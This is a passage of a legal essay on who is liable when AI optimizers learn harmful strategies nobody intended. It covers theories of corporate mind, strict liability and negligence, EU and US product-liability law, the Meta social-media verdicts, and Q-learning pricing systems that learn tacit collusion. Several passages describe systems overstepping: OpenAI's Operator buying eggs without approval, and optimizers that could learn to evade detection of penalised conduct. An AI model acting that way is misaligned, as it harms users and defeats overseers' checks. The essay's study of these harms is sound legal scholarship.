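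Bant's theory expressly includes automated tools. She would examine an algorithm's default settings and limits to find out what the company was trying to achieve. It is harder to decide whether an optimizer with a harmful strategy is working or malfunctioning. Bant asks whether a system ran "according to its terms", and a model that gains attention by spreading disinformation has done what its objective rewarded, though its developer may never have wanted that. Judging a system by what it does is convincing when the company has let the strategy continue for months. It is much less convincing on the first day, because a safeguard that nobody thought of may look like a deliberate omission only in hindsight. Captain Cook College's case is different because the college had the safeguards and removed them.

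Requiring the company to prove its mistake would also be controversial in a criminal trial, where the prosecution normally has to prove guilt. Without legislation, a court could probably use the theory only to draw inferences from the evidence.

### Diamantis's extended corporate mind

The American law professor Mihailis Diamantis proposes that the law treat some algorithms as part of a company's mind. His article *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020) draws on an argument by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes addresses in a notebook, and argued that the notebook is part of his mind if he relies on it as other people rely on their memories. Diamantis extends this argument to companies that rely on algorithms to store information and make decisions. In suitable cases, the law would treat the company as knowing what is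 on its servers and intending what its systems decide.

Treating an optimizer's decisions as the company's own would fill the main gap in *respondeat superior*. If a railroad's optimizer learned to send secret rebates, its decision would count as the railroad's. The proposal differs from Gabriel Hallevy's idea of prosecuting AI systems because the defendant is a company that already exists and can pay. It also differs from the theory of Bant, who denies that code makes autonomous decisions and looks at the whole business system that uses it.

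The objection about omniscience is even stronger here than it was for collective knowledge, since a company's servers hold far more than its employees know. A court could treat the company as knowing only the information that its system used. But that would reward companies for withholding data from their systems, and the haulier would count as knowing nothing about the dumping.

To decide whether the haulier intended the dumping, a court would have to choose among competing definitions of intent for software. Under the definition by Ward and colleagues, the haulier would not have intended it, because its system did not aim at dumping.

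Another objection is that it would be unfair to convict a company of a crime of intent when it had tested its system thoroughly and nobody could have foreseen the strategy the system chose. Diamantis's supporters can reply that *respondeat superior* already holds careful companies liable for the crimes of disobedient employees. That reply is partly convincing, but in those cases the employee is guilty of the crime, whereas here no person would be.

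Finally, many companies may use one system that a supplier owns and runs, which makes it hard to say which company's mind the system is part of. In a later article, *Employed Algorithms* (2023), Diamantis suggests treating an algorithm like an employee of any company that has substantial control over it and benefits substantially from it. This test would exclude a customer that cannot change the system, though both the developer and the deployer might qualify.

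The proposal seems most persuasive where a system demonstrably used the knowledge in question. If a lender's software lowered its offers to people it had identified as pensioners, a court could fairly treat the lender as knowing their ages. The proposal is much less persuasive as a way to attribute to a company an intent to defraud that no person had.

### The haulier in three countries

The table applies the existing rules to the three versions of the haulage example. It assumes that the offence is knowingly permitting illegal dumping, that the English events took place after 29 June 2026 and that the Australian Criminal Code applies.

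| | United States | England | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: nobody compares the prices | Probably not guilty, even if a court pools what employees know | Not guilty, because no senior manager has committed an offence | Probably not guilty; a goal of low cost is weak evidence of a bad culture |
| B: the manager ignores a warning about the price | Guilty if he knew of the dumping or was wilfully blind to it | Guilty if he was a senior manager and knew or was wilfully blind | Possibly guilty, especially if the company often ignored such warnings |
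| C: the manager learns of the dumping and carries on | Guilty | Guilty if he was a senior manager | Probably guilty, because of the manager's role or the company's culture |

The manager would probably count as senior in England, since disposal is a substantial part of a waste haulier's business. The English offence of failing to prevent fraud would add little, because illegal dumping is not itself a fraud.

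The countries differ more when the person who knows is junior. If the analyst discovered the dumping and told nobody, a US court might still attribute the analyst's knowledge to the haulier, because he gained it in the course of his job, but an English court applying section 250 would not.

### Sanctions that change the optimizer

A fine can make dumping unprofitable for the company, but the optimizer will go on choosing the same contractors until someone changes its objective or constraints. Suppose each of the haulier's 40 dumped loads weighed 20 tonnes. At a saving of $35 a tonne, the haulier saved $28,000. If the authorities detected such dumping only one time in ten, the fine would have to exceed $280,000 to make it unprofitable on average.

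A company might respond to the threat of a fine by adding the expected fine to the system's costs. That could make matters worse, because the system could then improve its score by choosing contractors who hide their dumping well. Setting a minimum price for contractors and checking their permits would be safer. Courts should therefore base the sentence partly on what the company has changed, and not only on how much it can pay.

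A conviction can also exclude a company from public contracts, which Slaughter and May suggest may hurt some companies more than the fine. Punishing the company does not protect the people who run it from prosecution, and a few US statutes make senior officers liable for offences they did not know about.

Prosecutors and courts can require changes directly. Deferred prosecution agreements sometimes provide for a monitor, an independent person who checks for a period of years whether the company is keeping its promises. US courts can also put a convicted company on probation and attach conditions. Monitors are often lawyers or accountants, but one who supervised an optimizer would need technical staff and access to logs. The monitor would also need the right to test each new version, because retraining can bring back a strategy the company thought it had removed.

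In England, deferred prosecution agreements are largely confined to economic crimes, and Parliament did not widen the list of eligible offences when it passed section 250. A prosecutor who thinks a company has committed an environmental offence may therefore have to choose between a full prosecution and doing nothing. Slaughter and May expect this to make some prosecutors more cautious.

An order to retrain a system would have to specify what must change. It could require a new objective, forbid certain actions or restrict the data the system uses, as the US government's civil settlement with the rent-pricing company RealPage does. It should also require the company to test for the original harm afterwards, since a system can comply with a new rule and still cause the same harm in another way.

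US regulators have already ordered companies to delete models. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, to delete facial recognition models built from users' photographs without proper consent. That was a civil case about data, but the same remedy could deprive a company of a system that had learned to commit crimes. Investigators would need to keep a sealed copy, because the model may be the best evidence of what happened. Separate orders may be needed for customers who already have copies.

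Deleting an optimizer does not remove the reason it found the strategy. If the haulier deleted its system and trained another on the same prices, with low cost as its only goal, the new system would probably choose the same contractors.

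## Liability without a guilty mind: strict offences, negligence and defective products

In version A of the haulage example, nobody at the company compares the contractors' rate with the lawful minimum, so a prosecutor who must prove knowledge or recklessness will probably fail. Legislators can avoid this difficulty by creating offences with no mental element. Civil law mostly avoids it already. For example, a farmer who finds a load of waste on his land can usually claim compensation without proving anyone's state of mind.

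### Offences with no mental element

Most of these are public-welfare offences. They cover areas such as food, medicines and pollution, where one lapse can hurt many people who cannot protect themselves. In *United States v. Balint* (1922), the Supreme Court held that a person could be guilty of selling narcotics without the required order form even if he did not know the drugs were narcotics.

Courts do not extend this approach to every statute that does not mention intent. In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), a man had taken spent bomb casings from an Air Force range, thinking the Air Force had abandoned them. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction because the crime was a form of theft, which had always required a guilty mind. Prosecutors are therefore unlikely to persuade a court that fraud or market manipulation is a strict offence.

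In *Alphacell v Woodward* (1972), the House of Lords upheld an English paper manufacturer's conviction for causing pollution that no one at the company knew about. The company kept dirty water in tanks beside a river and used pumps to stop them overflowing, but leaves and brambles blocked the pumps and the water ran into the river. The conviction stood because the company had chosen to run the plant that produced the pollution. A company that runs an optimizer is in much the same position, since it can cause a result that it never noticed.

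The haulier could still reply that its contractors caused the pollution. In *Empress Car* (1998), an unknown person opened the tap on a company's diesel tank, and the fuel ran into a river. The House of Lords held that the company had also caused the pollution, because vandalism is an ordinary fact of life. If waste from one of the forty loads had leaked into a river, a prosecutor could argue that dumping by underpaid contractors is just as ordinary. The argument is weaker than in *Empress Car* because the haulier no longer had the waste.

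### Responsible officers

In a few areas, American law also punishes individual managers without proof of fault. Joseph Dotterweich ran a company in Buffalo that bought medicines from manufacturers and sold them under its own label. Some were mislabelled and one was weaker than it should have been. The jury convicted Dotterweich but could not agree about the company, and the Supreme Court upheld his conviction five to four in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). It reasoned that Congress had preferred to put the risk on people who could at least find out about the danger rather than on the public, which could not.

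*United States v. Park* (1975) applied this rule to a much larger company. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse, wrote to Park, and found more when they returned. Park said he had left the problem to capable subordinates. The Court upheld his conviction and $250 fine. A prosecutor must show that the officer's position gave him the authority to prevent or correct the violation and that he failed to do so. The officer has a defence if he was powerless to prevent it.

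Suppose a food company tells an optimizer to reduce its electricity bill, and the system learns to let the warehouse refrigerators warm up at night. The executive in charge of the warehouses could be guilty even if he had never heard of it. Even if nobody can predict what such a system will learn, he should not be able to defend himself by claiming he was powerless if he could have set a maximum temperature or switched the system off.

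The doctrine mainly concerns food and drug law, so it would not cover most optimizers. The penalty can be more serious than Park's. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month prison sentences for two egg company executives after a salmonella outbreak, although prosecutors had not shown that the executives knew the eggs were contaminated.

### The defence of due diligence

The Supreme Court of Canada adopted a compromise in *R v Sault Ste Marie* (1978), a case that resembles the haulage example. The city had hired a contractor to dispose of its rubbish, the contractor's site polluted nearby streams, and prosecutors charged the city with causing or permitting the pollution. Justice Dickson held that for public-welfare offences the prosecutor normally has to prove only the prohibited act. The defendant can then avoid conviction by proving that it took all reasonable care, or that it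 reasonably believed in facts that would have made its conduct innocent. The court ordered a new trial at which the city could try to prove this defence. Canadian lawyers call this strict liability and use "absolute liability" for offences without the defence.

Putting the burden of proof on the defendant suits cases involving optimizers because the company holds the logs and test results. If nobody can explain why its system chose a strategy, the missing explanation counts against the company instead of the prosecutor. A company that had set sensible limits, tested for likely harms and followed up complaints would have a good defence even if its system found a way round these precautions.

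English waste law has a similar rule in section 34 of the Environmental Protection Act 1990. Anyone who produces, carries or disposes of waste must take reasonable measures to stop others from dumping it illegally and must hand it only to authorised people. Breach is a criminal offence, and the prosecutor need not prove that anyone knew of the dumping. This offence, unlike knowingly permitting an unlawful deposit, could cover the haulier in version A. Its managers would have to explain why they let a system choose contractors without checking a price or a permit.

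### Punishing the blameless

The main objection to strict offences is that they can punish people who did nothing wrong. A criminal conviction expresses blame, and it is unfair to blame someone who could not have avoided the offence. Canada's Supreme Court accepted this objection in 1985, when it held that a province could not combine absolute liability with imprisonment. A practical objection is that, if care is no defence, the threat of conviction gives a company no reason to take precautions unless they reduce the number of offences it expects to commit.

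Defenders reply that these offences deter harm better than the alternatives. Managers cannot benefit from ignorance, prosecutors do not need to prove a guilty mind, and companies that cannot control a dangerous activity have a reason to give it up. In *'Hard AI Crime': The Deterrence Turn*, Elina Nerantzi and Giovanni Sartor (2024) accept that nobody deserves punishment when an AI system, despite its designer's best efforts, does something that would be a crime if a person did it. They therefore propose a separate system of sanctions, outside criminal law, to deter the AI system itself. Economists have long modelled criminals as people who compare the gain from a crime with the expected penalty. Real people often do not behave like this, but an optimizer might, because its designers can build the penalty into its objective.

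Writing penalties into the system answers the fairness objection because it blames nobody. But it has the same weakness as adding expected fines to the haulier's costs, which is that the optimizer can do better by avoiding detection. Someone would also have to pay the real fine. A strict offence with a due-diligence defence therefore seems fairer and more useful than either absolute liability or penalties written into the system. It gives companies a reason to look for harmful strategies, and it spares companies that looked properly and found nothing.

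### Negligence and the Hand formula

A person who sues for negligence must usually show that the defendant owed a duty of care and caused the harm by failing to take reasonable care, for which an ordinary lapse is enough.

The best-known test of reasonable care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), which concerned a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank with its cargo of flour. The employee who should have been on board had been away for 21 hours. Judge Learned Hand compared three quantities: the burden of a precaution (B), the probability of harm without it (P) and the size of the loss (L). The defendant is negligent if it fails to take a precaution for which

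B < P × L

Few precautions prevent all harm, so B should be compared with the expected loss that the precaution would remove. In version A, suppose a check on contractors would cost the haulier $40,000 a year and prevent half of an expected clean-up cost of $200,000. The check would save $100,000, $60,000 more than it costs, so the haulier was careless to omit it.

The Hand formula counts losses to other people as much as losses to the company, so negligence law in effect requires the haulier to consider the clean-up cost that its system's objective left out.

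Even so, some victims of the dumping might receive nothing. A farmer must show that the check would more likely than not have kept the waste off his land. If the check would have stopped exactly half the dumping and nobody can say which half, he has shown only a 50 percent chance, which is not enough.

### When nobody knew the probability

The figure of $200,000 is known only because forty loads were later found. Courts are supposed to judge care by what a reasonable person would have expected beforehand, and the American Law Institute's current summary of negligence law refers to the *foreseeable* likelihood and severity of harm. The result for the haulier depends heavily on what it should have expected:

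| Expected dumping, out of 1,000 loads | Expected clean-up cost | Saving from the check | Negligent not to spend $40,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $50,000 | $25,000 | No |
| 16 | $80,000 | $40,000 | Break-even |
| 40 | $200,000 | $100,000 | Yes |
| 200 | $1,000,000 | $500,000 | Yes |

The haulier did not know the true figure, but it should not have treated the probability as zero. If it had thought its contractors were equally likely to be honest or to dump 40 loads, it should have expected them to dump 20 on average. The check would then have saved $50,000 on average and still been worth buying. English hauliers would find it hard to defend an estimate below 16, given that respondents to the national survey thought a fifth of all waste might be illegally managed.

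A company can also reduce its uncertainty cheaply. Suppose tracing 100 randomly chosen loads would cost $4,000. If 40 of the year's 1,000 loads were going to illegal sites, the sample would have about a 99 percent chance of including at least one. Failing to trace the sample could be negligent even if the managers had good reason to doubt that the full check was worthwhile.

The formula helps much less when nobody had thought of the type of harm. A reasonable person would then have put its probability close to zero, so the formula would have required almost no precautions. Negligence therefore also leaves a gap, though a smaller one than recklessness does.

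Some AI systems cause harm that their developers took precautions against. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes how OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without his permission, although OpenAI had built safeguards against unapproved purchases. Whether OpenAI was negligent depends on how good those safeguards were, which the reporter could not easily have found out.

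### Defective products

Product liability focuses on the product rather than the company's conduct. Lawyers distinguish between manufacturing defects, where one item differs from the plan, and design defects, where the plan is dangerous. A strategy a system learned does not fit neatly into either category, since nobody planned it but every copy of the system may follow it. "Design defect" seems the better description, because the strategy results from the objective, data and constraints the developer chose.

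In California, according to the Daily Journal's *Beyond the warning label*, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the risks of the design outweigh its benefits. The second test resembles the Hand formula, but in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978) the state's highest court made it more favorable to claimants. Once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks, and the jury may use hindsight. A strategy that surprised the developer can therefore still count against the design. Many other states require the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design. For the haulage system, a design with a minimum price would qualify.

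A company can also be liable for failing to warn of a danger. Notes to California's standard jury instructions, in Justia's *CACI No. 1205. Strict Liability*, explain that whether the failure was reasonable matters in negligence but not under strict liability. However, the danger must have been known or knowable when the company sold the product, so the company would not be liable for failing to warn of a strategy that no method existing at the time could have revealed.

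American courts have usually treated software as a service, to which product liability does not apply, though Haykel notes that this may be changing. Makers of self-driving technology had escaped liability in most cases until August 2025, when a US jury for the first time found Tesla partly liable for a crash involving its Autopilot system.

### Employees, animals and explosives

Companies are already liable for some harm without being at fault themselves. Under vicarious liability, the civil form of *respondeat superior*, an employer must pay for its employees' wrongs however carefully it chose and supervised them. An AI system is not an employee and cannot commit a civil wrong, so the rule does not apply to it directly. An employer is also not usually liable for the wrongs of independent contractors, which helps the haulier, though it may be liable for choosing them carelessly.

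Courts can often reach a similar result without vicarious liability. Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could claim a reduced fare after travelling. The airline refused to pay because its rules required him to ask beforehand. As Haykel reports, a Canadian tribunal held in 2024 that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, including what came from the chatbot. The tribunal treated the chatbot's words as the airline's own and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make them accurate.

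Other rules concern things that remain dangerous however careful their owner is. Someone who keeps a tiger must pay if it escapes and injures a neighbour. For dogs, the traditional rule makes the owner strictly liable only if he knew the dog was unusually dangerous, although many American states now make owners liable for any bite. The traditional rule would suit many optimizers. A company that knew its system had a dangerous tendency would pay for any further harm, even if it had tried to fix the problem.

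American courts also impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. They mainly ask whether the activity is uncommon and whether it creates a serious risk even when everyone takes reasonable care. Strict liability differs from negligence in who pays for harm that occurs despite reasonable care. If the haulier bought its $40,000 check, contractors would still dump half of the forty loads, and the clean-up would cost $100,000. The victims would bear that cost under negligence, because the haulier had been careful, but the haulier would bear it under strict liability. It would then have a reason to look for better precautions that no court had thought of, or to stop using the cheapest contractors.

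### Weil's proposal for advanced AI

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should treat training and deploying the most advanced AI systems as an abnormally dangerous activity, because even careful developers cannot yet make them reliably safe. Developers would then be strictly liable for the harm, and victims would not have to prove which precaution the developer should have taken. This avoids a weakness of negligence law, under which a judge can compare the costs of known precautions but cannot easily decide whether a company should have done more safety research.

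Bathaee objects to strict liability on the grounds that people cannot guard against what they cannot foresee. This is true of any particular harm, but a developer can respond to an uncertain danger without knowing what will go wrong, by testing for longer, giving the system less power or releasing it to fewer people.

Critics say that strict liability would discourage innovation. Developers share the benefits of a useful system with users and the public, so if they had to pay for all the harm, they might abandon projects that do more good than harm. Small companies and volunteers who publish free software could be most affected. Strict liability could also put AI at a disadvantage against human workers who are more dangerous but liable only for negligence. These are good reasons to be cautious about applying strict liability to every program. They are weaker for the few companies that train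 the most powerful systems, because those companies' mistakes could injure people who had no say in the risk and gained little from it.

The other major objection is that a defendant cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $1 billion could spend $30 million on a precaution that reduces the probability of a $10 billion disaster by one percentage point. The precaution would save society $100 million on average, but it would save the developer only $10 million, because the developer can lose no more than $1 billion. The developer would therefore be better off financially without the precaution. A severe enough disaster might also leave no courts to award damages.

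Weil would make developers pay earlier, when something smaller goes wrong, and would require them to carry insurance. For example, if an accident costs $1 million but had a one in 200 chance of becoming the $10 billion disaster, a court would add punitive damages of $50 million for the risk. However, courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the US Supreme Court has held that they should rarely be ten or more times the compensation. In the example they are fifty times as large. Experts would also disagree widely about the chance of disaster.

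Insurance is more practical, at least for losses that insurers can price. Haykel describes two alternatives. Companies could receive immunity in return for audits and disclosure, or a fund could pay victims without anyone deciding who was at fault. A fund would help victims of an insolvent developer, but it would give companies little reason to be careful unless the riskier ones paid more into it. Weil's proposal seems strongest if limited to strict liability for severe physical harm from the most capable systems, backed by compulsory insurance.

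### Europe's new rules

The European Union's Directive 2024/2853 on product liability, which member states must put into national law, applies to products that go on the market from 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 law and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must take account of any ability the product has to keep learning after sale. According to its preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

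The directive also makes such claims easier to prove. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence and may presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. It may also presume a defect when one seems likely but the technical complexity of the case makes it excessively difficult to prove.

The directive limits claims about optimizers in two ways. In most countries, manufacturers have a defence if scientific knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. A developer could use this defence if its system found a truly novel strategy, but not merely because its own staff had failed to look for the defect. The directive also compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury (including recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and loss of personal data. Customers who paid too much because of a pricing algorithm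 would have no claim under it.

For those cases, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. Claimants would still have had to prove fault, but courts could have presumed that the fault caused what the AI system did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it did not expect governments and the European Parliament to agree. National negligence laws therefore still govern most financial harm.

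### California and the AI LEAD Act

California passed a much shorter law, AB 316, which took effect in January 2026. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law does not create strict liability. The claimant must still prove negligence or a defect, and the defendant may still argue that it did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it.

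The AI LEAD Act, a U.S. Senate bill, would go further by classifying AI systems as products nationwide and letting individuals, states and the federal government sue developers. Senator Josh Hawley's office announced the bill in September 2025 (*Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025), and it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Durbin and Hawley stress in their summary, *AI LEAD Act*, that the bill would not tell companies which safety steps to take.

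The bill defines a system's design to include "unexpected skills or behaviors", which would settle the doubt about whether a learned strategy counts as a design defect. It lets claimants sue on several grounds. If they allege careless design, they normally have to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. They can also allege that the product was defective and unreasonably dangerous, which would make the developer strictly liable even if it had "exercised all possible care". Courts would have to decide how much danger is unreasonable, and to do so they would probably have to consider many of the same arguments about costs and benefits.

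Under the bill, a deployer would normally be liable only if it substantially changed the system or deliberately misused it. But if the developer were insolvent or beyond the reach of American courts, the deployer would be liable in its place. This partly solves the problem of defendants who cannot pay, though a small deployer may not be able to pay either. The haulier trained its own system, so it would count as a developer. Unlike the EU directive, the bill also covers financial loss.

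### The trials over social media

The largest test of these civil rules so far concerns apps that companies designed to hold people's attention. A woman known in court as K.G.M. or Kaley started using YouTube at six and Instagram at eleven, and later suffered from depression and body dysmorphia (distress about imagined or minor flaws in one's appearance). She sued Instagram's owner Meta, YouTube's owner Google, TikTok and Snap. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial.

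Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects American websites from liability for what their users post. K.G.M.'s lawyers therefore concentrated on features such as infinite scroll, which keeps adding posts as the user moves down the page, and autoplay, which starts the next video automatically. Meta argued that these features only led her to content that other people had made. Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to dismiss the case in the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025). She found evidence that the features themselves had harmed K.G.M. and left a jury to decide what had caused K.G.M.'s illness.

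The jury heard about five weeks of evidence. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) quotes one internal Meta document: "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens." Another showed that 11-year-olds kept returning to Instagram, which had a minimum age of 13, far more than to rival apps. The companies pointed to records of abuse at home and said that K.G.M.'s therapist had never noted social media as a cause of her problems.

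On 25 March 2026 the jury found both companies liable. The Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) records yes answers to all seven questions about Instagram. The jurors found that Meta had been negligent in designing or operating Instagram and that this negligence was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. They also found that Meta knew, or should have known, that Instagram was likely to be dangerous to minors, and had not adequately warned them. Under the "should have known" standard, a company that uses an optimizer cannot escape liability by never measuring the harm it causes.

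K.G.M. won $6 million. Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) reports $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta owing $2.1 million of the punitive damages and YouTube $900,000. Meta also owed 70 percent of the compensation, which brought its total to $4.2 million and YouTube's to $1.8 million. The claims before the jury were for negligence and negligent failure to warn, although some reports described the verdict as a finding that the apps were defective products.

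The case is a weaker example of unintended harm than it first appears. Fortune (2026) reported that the jury found malice, which allowed punitive damages, so the jurors did not think Meta and Google had made an innocent mistake. People also designed infinite scroll and autoplay. An optimizer chooses which post or video comes next, but the judge largely excluded that choice from the case. *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict is Troubling* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the judge's instruction that the companies were not liable for "recommending any third-party content". The verdict is therefore good evidence that a company can be negligent in pursuing engagement, but it does not decide who is responsible for a harmful strategy that a recommendation system learned.

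Ten-year-old Nylah Anderson died after TikTok's system recommended a video of a choking challenge that she had not searched for. According to the Daily Journal, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the algorithm's recommendations were TikTok's own speech, so section 230 did not protect the company. This reasoning would cover strategies that a system learned, but it may also help companies argue that the constitutional right to free speech protects their recommendations.

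Critics of the Los Angeles verdict doubt that anyone can separate design from content. In Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed*, law professor Eric Goldman calls the distinction "illusory" because organising posts is part of publishing them. Calvert cites Erwin Chemerinsky's point that television series and novels also use cliffhangers to keep their audience. R Street Institute's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech* warns that developers might restrict lawful but controversial answers to avoid being sued, because nearly everything an AI system does reflects some design decision.

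These objections have some force, since infinite scroll would not have harmed anyone without content to scroll through. But a claimant still has to prove that a feature was unreasonably dangerous and contributed to her illness, and few people could prove this about a novel. Causation is the more serious weakness, because one jury's finding about one woman is weak evidence of how social media affects children in general.

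Kuhl refused in June to overturn the verdict. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* quotes her finding that YouTube used features that would "maximize engagement to the point of creating addiction", regardless of the content. Both companies said they would appeal, and ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reported in July that Meta was appealing. The other Los Angeles test cases produced no second verdict over the next few months, because one after another was settled or withdrawn, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). Snap settled the last claims in the second trial in early November, during jury selection, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*.

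State governments won much larger sums, partly under other laws. In March a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms. Tech Policy Press' *Platform Design Litigation Yields Historic Verdicts Against Meta and Google* notes that the state alleged Instagram's algorithms had recommended would-be abusers' accounts to children. If so, this was a harmful strategy that probably nobody at Meta wanted, but the state could show that Meta's public statements were misleading without proving that anyone intended the recommendations. In August a New Mexico court ordered Meta to pay $567 million to address harm to young people, as Scripps News' *Court orders Meta to pay $567 million to address kids' mental health* (2026) reported. In October a $25 billion penalty in the same state concerned privacy and hate speech.

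Also in August, Meta agreed to settle with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. It would pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and another $5 billion if its main rivals adopted similar protections, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026). JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion, bringing the total to roughly $18 billion. A settlement is not a finding of liability, and the main agreement needed a court's approval.

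The terms of Meta's settlement may matter more than the money. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's office, 2026) lists a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, a block between midnight and 6 a.m., and an independent auditor. Teenagers could also choose a feed not personalised by an algorithm. Neither the time limits nor the unpersonalised feed requires anyone to discover how the system holds teenagers' attention. The limits restrict how much engagement the system can obtain from a teenager, whatever strategy it learns, and the feed removes the optimizer for those who choose it.

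### Discrimination without intent

American employers have been liable for the discriminatory effects of their hiring practices since *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which the Supreme Court held that an employer could not require diplomas and test scores that excluded far more black applicants than white ones and had no proven connection with the job. Under this rule, called disparate impact, an applicant must show that a practice disadvantages a protected group, and the employer must then show that it is job-related and necessary. Even then, the applicant wins if the employer refused an equally useful and less discriminatory alternative. If a hiring system learns to prefer people who live near the office, and this excludes most black applicants, the employer can be liable even though nobody intended it and the system had no data on race. Claimants who prove only disparate impact can obtain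 back pay and a change in the practice, but not punitive damages. In 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but applicants can still sue. A federal court in California has allowed a claim against Workday, a supplier of hiring software, to proceed.

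## What pricing algorithms learn when no one tells them to collude

Pricing systems can also cause harm that nobody intended. A system told to maximise profit may learn how rivals respond to its prices and so charge more than independent competitors normally would. Economists call such prices supracompetitive, and they call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices high without communicating. Whether systems can learn to do this is a separate question from whether it is illegal, because competition law usually requires an agreement.

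### Why a seller might not undercut its rival

Suppose two shops sell similar products and each chooses a high or low price every day. If both charge the low price, each earns 10 a day, and if both charge the high price, each earns 16. A shop that undercuts its rival earns 22 that day. The rival then charges the low price every day after that, and both shops earn 10 a day.

Whether undercutting pays depends on the weight, δ, that a shop places on the next day's profit compared with today's. Keeping the price high is worth

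16 + 16δ + 16δ² + … = 16 / (1 − δ)

and undercutting is worth

22 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 22 + 10δ / (1 − δ)

Multiplying both by (1 − δ) shows that the high price is at least as good when

16 ≥ 22(1 − δ) + 10δ, which means δ ≥ 6/12 = 1/2

Undercutting gains a shop 6 once and loses it 6 on every later day, so a shop that gives tomorrow more than half the weight of today does better by leaving its price alone. Both shops must be this patient for the prices to hold. Most businesses that change prices daily would be, since a day's delay hardly reduces the value of a profit.

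The threshold rises if a shop can hide its price cuts. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for this case. With the shops' profits plugged in, the threshold is 1 / (1 + ρ), where ρ is the chance that the rival detects a cut. If the rival detects a cut only half the time, δ must be at least two-thirds.

Neither shop has to promise anything, because each only needs to expect the other's response. But the calculation shows only that high prices can last. Charging the low price every day is stable too, and the algebra cannot predict which outcome two learning systems will reach. Researchers therefore let such systems compete in simulated markets, and many report the results as a profit-gain index:

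(actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Suppose each shop would earn 10 a day under ordinary competition and 16 if a monopolist owned both. If the shops earn 15 on average, the index is (15 − 10) / (16 − 10), or about 83 percent. It is zero under ordinary competition and 100 percent under monopoly. It can be negative even when prices are very high, because customers stop buying and profits fall below the competitive level.

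### The founding experiment

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each seller keeps a table that estimates the long-run value of every price it could charge in every situation. A situation was the pair of prices from the previous period, so with 15 possible prices the table had 3,375 entries. After each period the seller updates one entry:

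new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

Here α sets how quickly new experience replaces old. The sellers begin by choosing prices at random and experiment less as time passes.

The term for the next situation lets a seller learn that undercutting earns less in the long run. If δ is 0.95 in the shop example, a lasting high price is worth 320 and a lasting low price 200. Undercutting brings 22 now and 190 (0.95 × 200) afterwards, or 212 in total. The table's entry for undercutting therefore falls below its entry for the high price, although no programmer mentioned retaliation.

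Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning settings and ran 1,000 sessions for each. The average index ranged from 70 to 90 percent. In the combination they studied most closely, the average was 85 percent with two sellers, 64 percent with three and 56 percent with four.

They then forced one seller to cut its price for a single period. The other seller lowered its own price in the next period, and both gradually returned to their old prices, usually within five to seven periods. For example, when both had been charging 1.78, the other seller dropped to about 1.54. (The product cost 1.00 to supply, the competitive price was about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92.) This punishment was milder than in the shop example, but it still made the price cut unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases. The high prices depended on the ability to retaliate, since profits fell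 close to the competitive level when the sellers could not remember past prices or gave little weight to the future.

Learning took about 850,000 periods in a typical session, or several years if each period lasted a few minutes. Each seller also learned behavior that was largely specific to its rival. When the researchers paired trained sellers with new rivals, the index fell from 85 to about 20 percent, though it recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

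### High prices caused by poor learning

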